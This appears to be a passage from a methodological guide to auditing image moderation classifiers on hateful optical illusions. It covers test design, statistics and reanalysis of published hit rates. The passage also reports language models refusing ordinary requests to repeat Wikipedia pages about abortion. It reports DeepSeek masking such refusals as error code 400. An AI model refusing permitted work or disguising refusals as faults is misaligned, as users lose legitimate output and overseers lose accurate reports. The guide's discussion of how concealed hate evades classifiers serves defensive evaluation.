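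This matters most when developers train a detector on the same data. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) trained one on HatefulIllusion and reported a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. A detector could do well on this test by learning what digits look like and treating every other shape as hateful, although they call the digits "look-alikes". To prevent memorisation, they sensibly tested on messages kept out of training, but with only ten digits to divide up, few were left for the test. Their 17 false alarms, a rate of 9.4%, imply about 180 digit images, which is consistent with two digits in 30 scenes in each of three runs.

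Tests without illusions can also have easy controls. Chu and colleagues' harmless images show non-human characters in everyday, positive or neutral scenes. One of their detection methods raised only three false alarms on 3,650 such images. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't show how the method would treat a harmless picture containing a costume or prop that racist caricatures also use.

A better control looks like the hateful message but doesn't share its meaning. A pinwheel could be the control for a swastika, a high-voltage sign for the SS bolts, and an ordinary word of the same length with similar letters for a slur. The control should also share its scene with the hateful image. Chen and Soydaner print one such pair, made from the same scene description, in which one image hides the letter "L" and the other hides an extremist symbol.

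Photographs of temples and festivals that display religious swastikas belong among the open controls. In an illusion, however, much of the context that separates a religious swastika from a Nazi one may be missing. The auditor should ask people who know both uses to judge these illusions, and leave out any they disagree on.

Other harmless images show hateful symbols to document or oppose them. Examples are a Nazi uniform in a museum, a news photograph of a vandalised synagogue and a poster with a crossed-out swastika. Most belong among the open controls because they show the symbols openly, but a newspaper article that reproduces a hateful illusion to warn readers about it is a control for the hidden group. Flagging such images is sometimes correct. A product advertised only as detecting Nazi symbols should label the uniform, even if the platform then decides to leave the photograph up.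 The auditor should therefore report this group separately from pinwheels and warning signs.

The simplest control is the same surface scene with nothing hidden in it, but HatefulIllusion has no such images. The digit illusions are a partial substitute, because a scene that triggers a flag by itself would probably also trigger one with a digit hidden in it. However, if a system flags a digit illusion of a burning castle, testers can only tell whether the fire or the illusion triggered the flag by testing the same burning castle without the digit.

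### Measuring visibility

Knowing what to look for can change what a person sees. Psychologists study this with two-tone images, photographs reduced to patches of black and white. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, adults recognised 63% of such images unaided, and recognised them almost automatically after seeing the original photographs. The images used in *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types of Prior Knowledge in Perceptual Inference* were nearly impossible to make out without first seeing the originals. A list of possible messages gives away less than the original picture, but it could still have made some of the HatefulIllusion images more obvious to the annotators than to someone without the list.

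Viewing time also affects whether people can read a hidden message. In *SMSP* (2026), a study of how people and AI models perceive illusions, ten people read hidden characters almost perfectly when they had unlimited time. All ten squinted and moved back from the image without being told to. Their accuracy dropped to 60.0% when each image appeared for only one second, and someone scrolling through a feed may not look for much longer.

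Li and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They showed six posts to 114 people without mentioning hidden words, and 64% to 89% of the answers were correct, depending on the type of image and the device. All six posts were harmful, so anyone who always answered "harmful" would have scored 100%. Phone users did better than desktop users on all three types of image, though only 17 people used desktops. When told to search for hidden words, four people found 96% to 98% of them. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the first group judged whether posts were harmful and the second read hidden words.

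An auditor can measure visibility better by recruiting people from outside the project and questioning them in stages. The consent form has to warn of offensive material, but it need not say the material is hidden. Participants first see an image at phone size for a few seconds and describe it. They then get unlimited time, may shrink the image or step back, and say whether it contains anything else. They see the list of possible messages only at the end. The auditor records the stage at which each person first names the message.

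Participants must be free to answer that they see nothing, and some images should have nothing hidden in them. *ControlTrace* (2026), a study of hidden-content recognition by AI models, includes such images and allows the answer "none". But its question first states that the image contains a hidden animal or object, which could push a human participant to invent one. "Do you see anything else in this image?" is more neutral.

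Self-reports are not enough, since people may wrongly believe they have recognised something. In *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, participants had to name what they saw, and the researchers checked the answers against a predetermined list of acceptable responses. For hate symbols, the list should include descriptions as well as names. A participant who reports a bearded man rubbing his hands has seen the Happy Merchant, even without knowing its name or meaning.

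No participant should see the same message twice, because the first viewing affects the second. Finding even one hidden message may prompt a participant to search all the later images. Short sessions with mostly harmless images reduce this problem, and the auditor can check for it by separately analysing responses to the first hidden message each participant sees.

Deciding how many viewers must read a message before it counts as visible is a matter of judgement. *Object recognition is enabled by an experience-dependent appraisal of visual features* classed a two-tone image as simply recognisable only if more than 95% of 60 volunteers identified it at first sight. That is too strict for moderation, since an image that a third of users can read may still do harm. It is more useful to publish the share of viewers who read each image and the classifier's hit rates for several bands of that share.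 Each image needs a reasonable number of viewers, because if 14 of 20 people read it, the true share could lie anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

If no person can read the hidden message in an image, failing to flag it should not count as a miss, because for moderation purposes the image is just a picture of a forest or a street. Including such images also lowers the measured hit rate. A system that flags a quarter of the 1,571 readable illusions in HatefulIllusion, and none of the 289 unreadable ones, has a hit rate of 0.25 on the readable images but 0.21 on all 1,860.

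According to TrustAIRLab's *Hateful Illusions*, the project's code page, the download contains all 1,860 attempts and 300 digit illusions, each with a visibility label of 0, 1 or 2. A tester has to remove the images labelled 0, which is easy to overlook. Chen and Soydaner seem to have left them in, because they have exactly 30 hateful test images for each message.

Images that people can read only with a hint should stay in the test. Whoever posts the image can put the hint in the caption, and members of an extremist forum may not need one.

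## Running the queries and scoring the answers

An auditor who tests a system from outside can only send it images and record the answers. To compare explicit and concealed images fairly, the auditor has to keep everything else about the test the same. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, or the auditor compresses one batch of images more than another, the hit rates could differ for reasons unrelated to concealment.

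### Fixing the conditions in advance

Before sending the first image, the auditor writes down the flag rule for each product, the number of repeats and how errors will be handled, and saves this plan with a date. An auditor who sets thresholds after seeing the scores can make almost any product look good or bad, even without meaning to. It helps to try the plan on a few images that won't be in the test, which might reveal that a product never returns a score as high as the chosen threshold.

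The plan also names the version of each model. Researchers learned why this matters from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service. They report that Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a version or publishing a list of changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring, in February 2023, the openings of about 100,000 sentences that Perspective had scored before September 2020. The number that scored above the 0.5 threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676. When they rescored the output of 37 language models in a public benchmark, one model moved from 35th to 23rd place. Google will close the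 service on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to check an old score by repeating the query.

Some vendors offer fixed versions. OpenAI's reference page for its moderation model, *omni-moderation*, lists a dated snapshot, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", and the name "omni-moderation-latest", which can point to a newer model at any time. The auditor should request the snapshot. The sample response in OpenAI's guide has only the "latest" name in its model field, so an auditor could not tell from a log of such responses which version produced them.

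If a vendor offers no fixed version, the auditor can record the date of every query and use a control set to check for changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore the same control texts whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if those scores have changed. An image auditor could send the same 100 images at the start and end of each session. Sending the whole test set in random order also helps, because an unannounced update then affects explicit, concealed and harmless images about equally.

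Every product should receive the same image files. OpenAI accepts images of up to 20 MB and Azure only 4 MB, so it is better to prepare one copy of each image that meets the strictest limit. Using identical files matters more for illusions than for ordinary photographs. Qu and colleagues found that blurring an illusion and changing its contrast can greatly change whether a system flags it, and a careless upload script could have a similar effect. The log should therefore include each image's dimensions, format, compression and checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. If the audit is about a particular platform, the auditor should first resize the images the way that platform does.

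Services may also process input in undocumented ways. For example, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its published documentation did not mention. An image service might shrink pictures before scoring them, so it helps to send a few explicit images at several sizes and check whether the scores change.

### Repeated queries and errors

A system can give different answers to the same query. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages every two weeks. When GPT-4.1 began refusing pages about abortion, they sent it some pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular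 rounds. A single query on a borderline item like this could record either answer.

Moderation classifiers are usually steadier, but auditors should allow for some variation. Dai and colleagues also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation API, which gave inconsistent results for 92 of them (2.95%) over the collection period. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the API as constant between announced updates. The inconsistencies could come from randomness or unannounced changes, and repeating the queries on the same day would help separate the two.

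The auditor rarely needs to repeat every query. They can send a random sample of 100 images five times each, and repeat the rest only if the answers for the same image often differ. Repeats don't add images to the test set, so five misses on the same hidden swastika are evidence about only one image.

The auditor should save the full response to each request, because software that looks only for a flag will record a failed request as a pass. If a request fails, the auditor retries it unchanged, and if it fails again, records an error as a separate outcome. Suppose a service flags 30 of 100 hateful images, passes 60 and returns errors for 10. The hit rate is 0.30 if errors count as passes, 0.33 if they are left out and 0.40 if they count as flags. The same choice affects the false-alarm rate on harmless images.

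Some errors are moderation decisions. In the study by Dai and colleagues, DeepSeek often refused a page by returning error code 400, which normally means a badly formed request. These requests were correctly formed, and the accompanying message was "Content Exists Risk". GPT-5 sometimes did much the same, with a safety message that its documentation did not list. An auditor who logs only the codes would mistake these refusals for technical faults.

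### Prompts, refusals and automatic graders

With a general model or a guard model, the prompt is part of what the auditor is testing. Qu and colleagues used three yes-or-no prompts and averaged the results. The first gave no hint, the second told the model to look for hidden patterns, and the third told it that the image was a deceptive illusion. A platform doesn't know which uploads are illusions, so the first prompt is the closest to ordinary use. Reporting the results for each prompt separately is more informative than averaging them. The auditor also has to test the harmless controls with the prompts that contain hints, because a model told to expect a hidden message may report one that isn't there.

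Each image should go into a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The auditor also records the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Qu and colleagues set it to 1.0. At that setting, the same image and prompt can easily produce different answers, so repeating each query is especially useful.

A general model might also decline to answer. A refusal may mean that the model recognised a slur, or that it reacted to something harmless. The most practical rule is to count a refusal as a flag if the platform would send the image to a human moderator, and as a pass if it would publish the image. The auditor must apply whichever rule they choose to the harmless controls too, and should report the number of refusals in the results.

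The reason a model gives for refusing is weak evidence of what it detected. Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals in the Wikipedia study mentioned the length of the text. One page refused for this reason was long, but the model had repeated more than 380 longer pages. Refusals are also hard to find automatically. Dai and colleagues searched for set phrases such as "I can't repeat", which they collected by reading each model's first round of answers. GPT-5 worded its refusals differently from GPT-4.1, so it needed its own list.

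The auditor also needs a rule for scoring unclear answers. A model might describe a ruined building and add that some symbols can be offensive, without making clear whether the image contains one. For each free-text answer, the auditor can record separately whether the model named the hidden message and whether it called the image hateful. This helps distinguish a model that missed the message from one that didn't know it was hateful.

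Auditors often use a second model to grade thousands of answers, and they need to check its grades against human ones. Qu and colleagues asked the models they tested to describe any hidden message, then used a Llama model to judge the answers. They also labelled 300 answers by hand for each type of message. The judge agreed with the human labels on 99.1% of answers about slurs and slogans, 94.0% about symbols and 100% about digits.

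When correct answers are rare, 94% agreement can still leave a large error in the measured accuracy. Here, the judge was wrong on 18 of the 300 answers about symbols. Across the nine models, it accepted only about 1.4% of such answers as correct, or about four in 300. If the sample was typical, at most about four of the 18 errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, and at least about 14 were correct answers that it rejected. The models would then have named the symbol in roughly 5% to 7% of cases, which is still very low but several times the reported figure. For rare outcomes, it is better to have people label every answer the judge accepts and a random sample of those it rejects, without seeing its verdicts.

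### A worked model from text moderation

The most thorough outside audit of commercial moderation services tested only text, but much of its design carries over to images. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation API and Perspective. They drew the texts from four public datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mainly explicit, while ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain more coded or implied hate. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, links people's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group.

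The services missed a large share of the coded hate.

| Service | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: false alarms | SBIC: hateful texts missed | SBIC: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 7.2% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google text moderation | 35.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 33.2% | 5.6% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
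| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

OpenAI's result on ToxiGen may be unreliable. On a balanced dataset, its two error rates imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper gives 70.3%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If the wrong figure is the share of hateful texts missed, the correct value is about 54%. ToxiGen is also partly machine-generated, and Hartmann and colleagues disagreed with its labels relatively often.

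A second experiment compared the scores of sentences that differed only in the group they named. Changing "straight" to "gay", for instance, raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. Harmless controls serve the same purpose in an image audit. A third experiment estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision by masking words and querying the services again. This took more than a million queries and, for the slowest services, two weeks of continuous requests.

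The researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, 6% to 9% of the false alarms were counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate and often repeat its vocabulary. These percentages don't measure how often the services flag counter-speech. Neutral sentences that only mentioned a group made up 6% to 27% of the false alarms. The researchers also found faults in the datasets, judging that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful. An image auditor should likewise examine a sample of errors before blaming the system for all of them.

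Hartmann and colleagues ran the first two experiments in March and April 2024 and repeated them that summer, with consistent results, so their figures describe the services as they were in 2024. They did not test images and left that to future research, so the miss rates in the table cannot be used to predict how any service handles a hidden symbol.

Hartmann and colleagues address their advice on thresholds mainly to vendors, who they say should recommend thresholds for specific uses and warn customers where a model is likely to fail. Of the five, only Perspective came with detailed guidance, and the others largely left the choice to customers. To get one score per text, the researchers chose the categories that best matched each dataset and took the highest score among them. An auditor who does the same should name the categories in the flag rule in advance, so that the choice doesn't make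 the product look better than it is.

### Comparing systems at every threshold

A hit rate means little by itself, because a system that flags everything scores 100%. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google's service, one of the five text services, flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful. It therefore flagged at least 185 of the hateful statements, a hit rate of at least 92.5%, but also at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. On Civil Comments, the same service missed the smallest share of hateful texts, 1.8%, but had the lowest accuracy of the five.

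Comparing products by their hit rates and false-alarm rates at one threshold each can mislead if one product's threshold is stricter than another's. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The curve begins where the system flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the better the system, the further its curve rises above that line.

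The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier's scores separate hateful images from harmless ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three hateful images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hateful image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

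Ranking classifiers by AUC can reverse the order given by the share of hateful content they catch. On ToxiGen, Amazon's service caught 48.1% of the hateful texts and Perspective caught 24.6%, but Perspective had the higher AUC, 0.829 against 0.792. It separated hateful from harmless texts slightly better overall, and caught fewer hateful ones because its threshold was so strict that it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts. A customer could have caught more with Perspective by lowering the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues likewise suggest that threshold settings explain some of the errors.

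An AUC also includes thresholds that no platform would use, such as one that blocks half of all harmless images. Two systems with the same AUC can differ greatly where false alarms are rare, so the auditor should also report the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate, such as 1%. Some products don't return enough detail for a full curve. Azure's four severity levels give only three points between the curve's endpoints, and a yes-or-no answer gives only one.

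Vendors sometimes publish the area under a different curve, which plots precision against the hit rate. OpenAI reports 0.790 on this measure for hate in text. Random guessing would get a score equal to the share of the test data that is hateful, so 0.790 would be impressive if that share were 5% but poor if it were 75%. Unlike AUCs, these scores can't be compared across datasets with different shares of hateful content.

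### How much a small test can establish

Two of the services in Qu and colleagues' audit flagged none of the 23 explicit slurs and slogans. This doesn't prove that their true hit rate on such images is zero. If it were 14%, the chance of 23 misses in a row would still be about 3%. The usual textbook margin of error is no help here, because it shrinks to zero when there are no hits. The Wilson interval doesn't have this flaw. For *n* images without a hit, its lower end is 0 and its upper end is

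upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 23 images this is 3.84 / 26.84, or about 14%. With 230 images and no hits it would be 1.6%.

This calculation assumes that the images are independent, which images with the same hidden message are not. The design effect measures how much precision the overlap costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of images per message, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results for images that share a message. ρ is 0 if results for the same message are no more alike than results for different messages, and 1 if the system always flags either all the images of a message or none. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would be equally informative.

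HatefulIllusion has 1,571 readable illusions of 62 messages, so *m* is about 25.3. If ρ were 0.2, an invented but plausible value, the design effect would be about 5.9 and the effective sample size about 268. A measured hit rate of 20% would then have a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points instead of 2.0. The formula is only approximate because it assumes the same number of images for every message and ignores the overlap in scenes. It is mainly useful for planning, where it shows that adding messages helps much more than adding scenes. With the same ρ, 62 messages in 30 scenes each are equivalent to about 274 independent images, while 186 messages in 10 scenes each are equivalent to about 664, although both sets contain 1,860 images.

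To test whether concealment lowers the hit rate, the auditor should compare the explicit and concealed versions of each message as a pair. McNemar's test does this using only the pairs with different results, since a message that the system catches or misses in both versions says nothing about the effect of hiding it. In the earlier invented example of 40 messages, the classifier's results would be:

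| | Concealed version flagged | Concealed version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit version flagged | 8 | 22 |
| Explicit version missed | 2 | 8 |

If *b* is the number of messages flagged only in the explicit version and *c* the number flagged only in the concealed version, then

test statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

which here is 20² / 24, or 16.7. If concealment made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, and one as high as 16.7 about once in 20,000 tests. When *b* and *c* add up to fewer than about 25, as they do here, an exact version of the test is safer. It asks how often 24 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 2, and the answer is similar, about once in 28,000.

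The test shows only that there is a difference, so the auditor should also report its size. The hit rate fell by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 32 to 68. Each message should supply just one pair. If each message appears in 30 scenes, the auditor can calculate the drop for each message and resample whole messages to get the interval. The same test can compare two products on the same images, where *b* is the number of images that only the first product flagged and *c* is the number that only the second flagged.

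### False alarms when hateful images are rare

Test sets often contain as many hateful images as harmless ones, but hateful images make up a much smaller share of a platform's uploads. Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 100 are concealed hateful ones and the rest harmless. A system with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would correctly flag about 95 images and wrongly flag about 50,000.

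| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Passed | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The system catches 95 of the 100 hateful images and wrongly flags about 50,000 harmless ones. Only one flag in 527 is correct, a precision of 0.2%. At 30 seconds per flagged image, moderators would need about 417 hours to find the 95 hateful ones. In a test with 100 hateful and 100 harmless images, the same system would make 95 correct flags and five wrong ones, a precision of 95%.

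The same problem affects how scores should be interpreted. When OpenAI launched its moderation model, it said it had calibrated the scores to reflect how likely content is to belong to a category. About 80% of the texts that score 0.8 for a category should then belong to it, but only if the mix of content resembles the calibration data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* explains that Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. On a site where toxic comments are rare, a much smaller share of high-scoring comments would be toxic.

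Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the wrong flags in the example to about 1,000, and nearly one flag in 11 would be correct. But a small test cannot confirm such a low rate. If a system flagged none of 260 harmless illusions, the number Qu and colleagues tested, the upper limit of the Wilson interval would still be almost 1.5%, or nearly 15,000 wrong flags per million harmless images. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the auditor would need to test about 3,800 harmless images without a false alarm. Most of them should be ordinary uploads from the platform, because a false-alarm rate measured on illusions may not apply to holiday photographs and screenshots.

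## What six classifiers caught and missed

The 2025 study by Qu and colleagues appears to be the only published audit that gives results for named moderation classifiers on hateful illusions. Each of the six classifiers they tested caught less than a quarter of the 1,571 readable hateful illusions, and the one that caught the most also flagged many illusions that hide only a digit.

### Results on open and hidden messages

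The table gives hit rates, except in the last column. The number of images is in brackets, and "slurs" includes slogans.

| Classifier | Explicit slurs (23) | Explicit symbols (39) | Hidden slurs (604) | Hidden symbols (967) | False alarms on digit illusions (260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
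| Microsoft image service | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.00 |
| Microsoft multimodal API | 0.217 | 0.436 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.652 | 0.231 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.02 |
| Q16 | 0.696 | 0.846 | 0.209 | 0.245 | 0.17 |

Qu and colleagues give the same top figure for hidden messages, 0.245, in the abstract of the version they published at ICCV, a computer vision conference. Chen and Soydaner later misreport Q16's hit rates on hidden symbols as 0.190 for easily visible ones and 0.245 for faint ones. The original figures are 0.258 and 0.190. The error makes it look as if Q16 detects faint symbols more often than visible ones.

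Qu and colleagues also report the average hit rate across the six classifiers, which is 0.268 on explicit slurs, 0.304 on explicit symbols, and about 0.05 or less on hidden messages. These averages are not very informative, because Q16 alone accounts for about four-fifths of the average on hidden messages, and three of the other five classifiers rarely flag explicit images either.

OpenAI's model, SafeSearch and Microsoft's image service together flagged only one explicit slur, so their results can't show how much hiding a slur reduces detection. Their results on symbols are slightly more informative. SafeSearch flagged six of the 39 explicit symbols (15%) but under 2% of the hidden ones, and Microsoft's service fell from 13% to 1%. However, SafeSearch has no hate category, so it is unclear why it flagged those six images. It also isn't certain which Microsoft product Qu and colleagues used.

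### Microsoft's multimodal API

The clearest evidence that concealment causes misses comes from Microsoft's multimodal API, which does cover hate in images. It flagged 22 of the 62 explicit images (five slurs and 17 symbols). At the same rates, it would have flagged about 550 of the illusions, but it flagged only about three.

The difference is too large to be explained by the overlap between images that share a message. Three flags can involve at most three messages, so of the 22 messages the service recognised in the open, it missed at least 19 in every scene. McNemar's test leads to a similar conclusion, even if one flagged illusion is enough for a message to count as caught. In the case least favourable to an effect of concealment, all three flags belong to messages the service missed in the open, leaving 22 messages caught only in the open and three caught only when hidden. If concealment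 made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 6,000 tests. Some of the drop may still come from the surface scenes, which the explicit images lack.

The service also did poorly on explicit images, missing 18 of 23 slurs in plain view, although Microsoft says it reads the words in a picture. The threshold may be partly responsible, but it is unclear which of Azure's severity levels counted as a flag. *Aetheria* (2025), which compares a new moderation system with existing ones, used Azure Content Safety with a threshold of 2, the lowest level above "safe", because that worked best in tuning. If Qu and colleagues counted only higher levels, a customer using 2 might catch more explicit images and perhaps more illusions, but with more false alarms.

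### Q16 compared with guessing

Q16 has by far the highest hit rate on illusions. It flagged 363 of the 1,571, or 0.231. It also flagged 17% of the digit illusions, about 44 of 260. Qu and colleagues describe the false-alarm rates of all the systems as consistently low and conclude that the systems are generally reliable on safe examples. That is fair for the other five classifiers, but not for Q16, whose false-alarm rate is almost three-quarters of its hit rate. Its balanced accuracy is

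(0.231 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.53

and guessing gives 0.50. In a set with equal numbers of hateful and digit illusions, about 58% of Q16's flags would be correct.

The gap between the two rates is 6.1 percentage points. Whether it is more than chance depends on how much independent information the images provide. If every image were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.231 × 0.769 / 1,571 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 260) = 0.026

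so the gap would be 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one that large only about 2% of the time, and most researchers would call it significant.

But the hateful illusions share 62 messages, and the harmless ones share only ten digits. Assume again that ρ, the correlation between results for images with the same message, is 0.2, since it can't be calculated from the published totals. The design effect is then about 5.9 for the hateful images and 6.0 for the digits. Multiplying the two terms under the square root by these factors raises the standard error to 0.063, which is about the size of the gap itself. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6 to +18 percentage points.

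| Assumed ρ | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.038 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.063 | 1.0 |

The gap stops being significant at the usual 5% level once ρ exceeds about 0.02. With ρ at 0.2, the 260 harmless digit illusions carry only about as much information as 43 independent images, and they account for more than four-fifths of the variance. Even unlimited new hateful messages would reduce the standard error only from 0.063 to 0.057, so anyone repeating the test should add new harmless shapes first.

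The six-point gap might be real despite this calculation. If Q16 reacts mainly to surface scenes, results for the same message may be almost uncorrelated, and ρ could be close to zero. Both groups also appear to use the same 30 scenes, so scene effects would largely cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. Even a real gap would be small, though, and with digits as the only controls, it would not necessarily mean that Q16 recognized hate.

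The scenes alone could produce rates like these. If Q16 flagged every image set in five of the 30 scenes, such as a burning castle or a damaged building, and nothing else, it would flag 17% of images whatever they hid, or 23% with seven such scenes. Q16 and the dataset are free to download, so anyone could check this by rerunning the classifier and comparing hateful and digit illusions scene by scene.

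Q16 flagged 33 of the 39 explicit symbols, but it might have flagged some of them because it reacts to any bold emblem. Qu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for plain pictures of digits or other harmless shapes, so it is uncertain how many of the flags came from recognising hate.

### Visible and faint illusions

A classifier that detects the hidden message should do much better on the illusions labelled easily visible than on the faint ones. The next table combines slurs and symbols. Its counts are reconstructed from rounded hit rates, so a few may be off by one.

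| Classifier | Visible illusions flagged (of 1,031) | Faint illusions flagged (of 540) | False-alarm rate on digits | Balanced accuracy, all illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 10 (1.0%) | 5 (0.9%) | 1% | 0.50 |
| Google SafeSearch | 13 (1.3%) | 10 (1.9%) | 3% | 0.49 |
| Microsoft image service | 9 (0.9%) | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Microsoft multimodal API | 3 (0.3%) | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
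| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 50 (4.8%) | 5 (0.9%) | 2% | 0.51 |
| Q16 | 260 (25.2%) | 103 (19.1%) | 17% | 0.53 |

Q16's flag rate is only six points higher on visible illusions than on faint ones. Its rate on faint illusions is only two points above its false-alarm rate on digits, so there is no real evidence that it detects faint messages. It may detect a few visible ones, since its rate on those is eight points above the digit rate, but with ρ at 0.2 that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. Most of Q16's flags are probably reactions to the surface scene.

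OpenAI's model flagged visible and faint illusions at the same low rate, while SafeSearch flagged faint illusions slightly more often than visible ones. SafeSearch also flagged digit illusions at twice the rate of hateful ones. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the two products' documentation.

The safety checker's hit rate is much lower than Q16's, but its pattern looks more like detection. It flagged visible illusions about five times as often as faint ones. When Qu and colleagues turned the checker on for all 1,860 generated images, it blocked 3.0%, which is 55 or 56 images. In the main test, it flagged 55 of the readable illusions. If it behaved the same way both times, it flagged at most one of the 289 images that nobody could read. This suggests that the checker responds very weakly to the hidden shape. Whether it responds to the hateful meaning is less clear, because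 it also flagged about 2% of the digits. It still lets through more than 95% of the illusions that people can read at a glance.

All these figures are for unaltered images. Some classifiers do considerably better on blurred images, but a platform that sends uploads to a classifier without altering them would get results like those in the table.

### Newer tests of commercial services

No later study appears to have repeated the audit on any of the six classifiers. Chen and Soydaner used the same dataset in 2026 but copied the 2025 scores instead of running the classifiers again. A few newer studies have tested commercial services on related material.

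Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's moderation API, Amazon Rekognition and SafeSearch. They compared all three on 1,000 pornographic images, of which OpenAI's API flagged 91.2%, Rekognition 96.2% and SafeSearch 98.5%. SafeSearch, which caught about 1.5% of the hateful illusions, caught nearly all the pornography, a category it is supposed to cover. A classifier's good result on one kind of content could easily mislead a buyer about its performance on another.

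The study contains almost nothing about hate. Alecci and colleagues left hate images out of their main collection of unsafe pictures because OpenAI documents that category as text only. They sent OpenAI's model 11,605 memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes collection, and it flagged 1,337 of them (11.5%). The collection also contains harmless memes, and the paper doesn't separate the two groups, so this figure doesn't show how often the model caught hateful memes or wrongly flagged harmless ones. Amazon Rekognition has labels for hate symbols, but in this study it received only pornographic images. The main finding is that, after a simple edit, all three services passed some images they had previously flagged.

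Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, studied a different kind of concealment, in which pictures are harmless individually but harmful together. In their example, scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down suggest an overdose. They tested four services on 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets of pictures. Because the services accept one picture at a time, the researchers joined each set into a single image.

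| Service | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 16.4% | 3.5% | 0.56 |
| Baidu image moderation | 22.0% | 3.5% | 0.59 |
| Alibaba AI Guardrails | 10.5% | 4.9% | 0.53 |
| Tencent image moderation | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0.57 |

Like Q16, Tencent's service has the highest hit rate mainly because it flags more of everything. Baidu's is better at telling harmful sets from harmless ones. The results don't show how well each service detects hateful illusions, because hate and extremism is only one of seven categories in the dataset and Lv and colleagues don't report it separately for each service. OpenAI's hits may have come from self-harm and violence, which its model does check for in images. The contents of these pictures are easy to see, so the misses have more to do with reasoning than with vision.

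*Seeing beyond the pixels*, an undated post by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, is the closest thing to a second test on illusions. It describes an evaluation of 34 tools, including programs that read text, VLMs and commercial classifiers, on images with hidden text, and reports that all the tools fell short. This agrees with the 2025 audit and covers more kinds of illusion. But the post is weak evidence about any particular product because it doesn't name the commercial classifiers or give their individual hit rates, and it presents Thoughtworks' own detector as the solution.

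### Vendor responses and missing retests

Qu and colleagues say they disclosed the weaknesses to the relevant platforms but report no reply. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have responded publicly to the findings or announced a fix for hidden messages.

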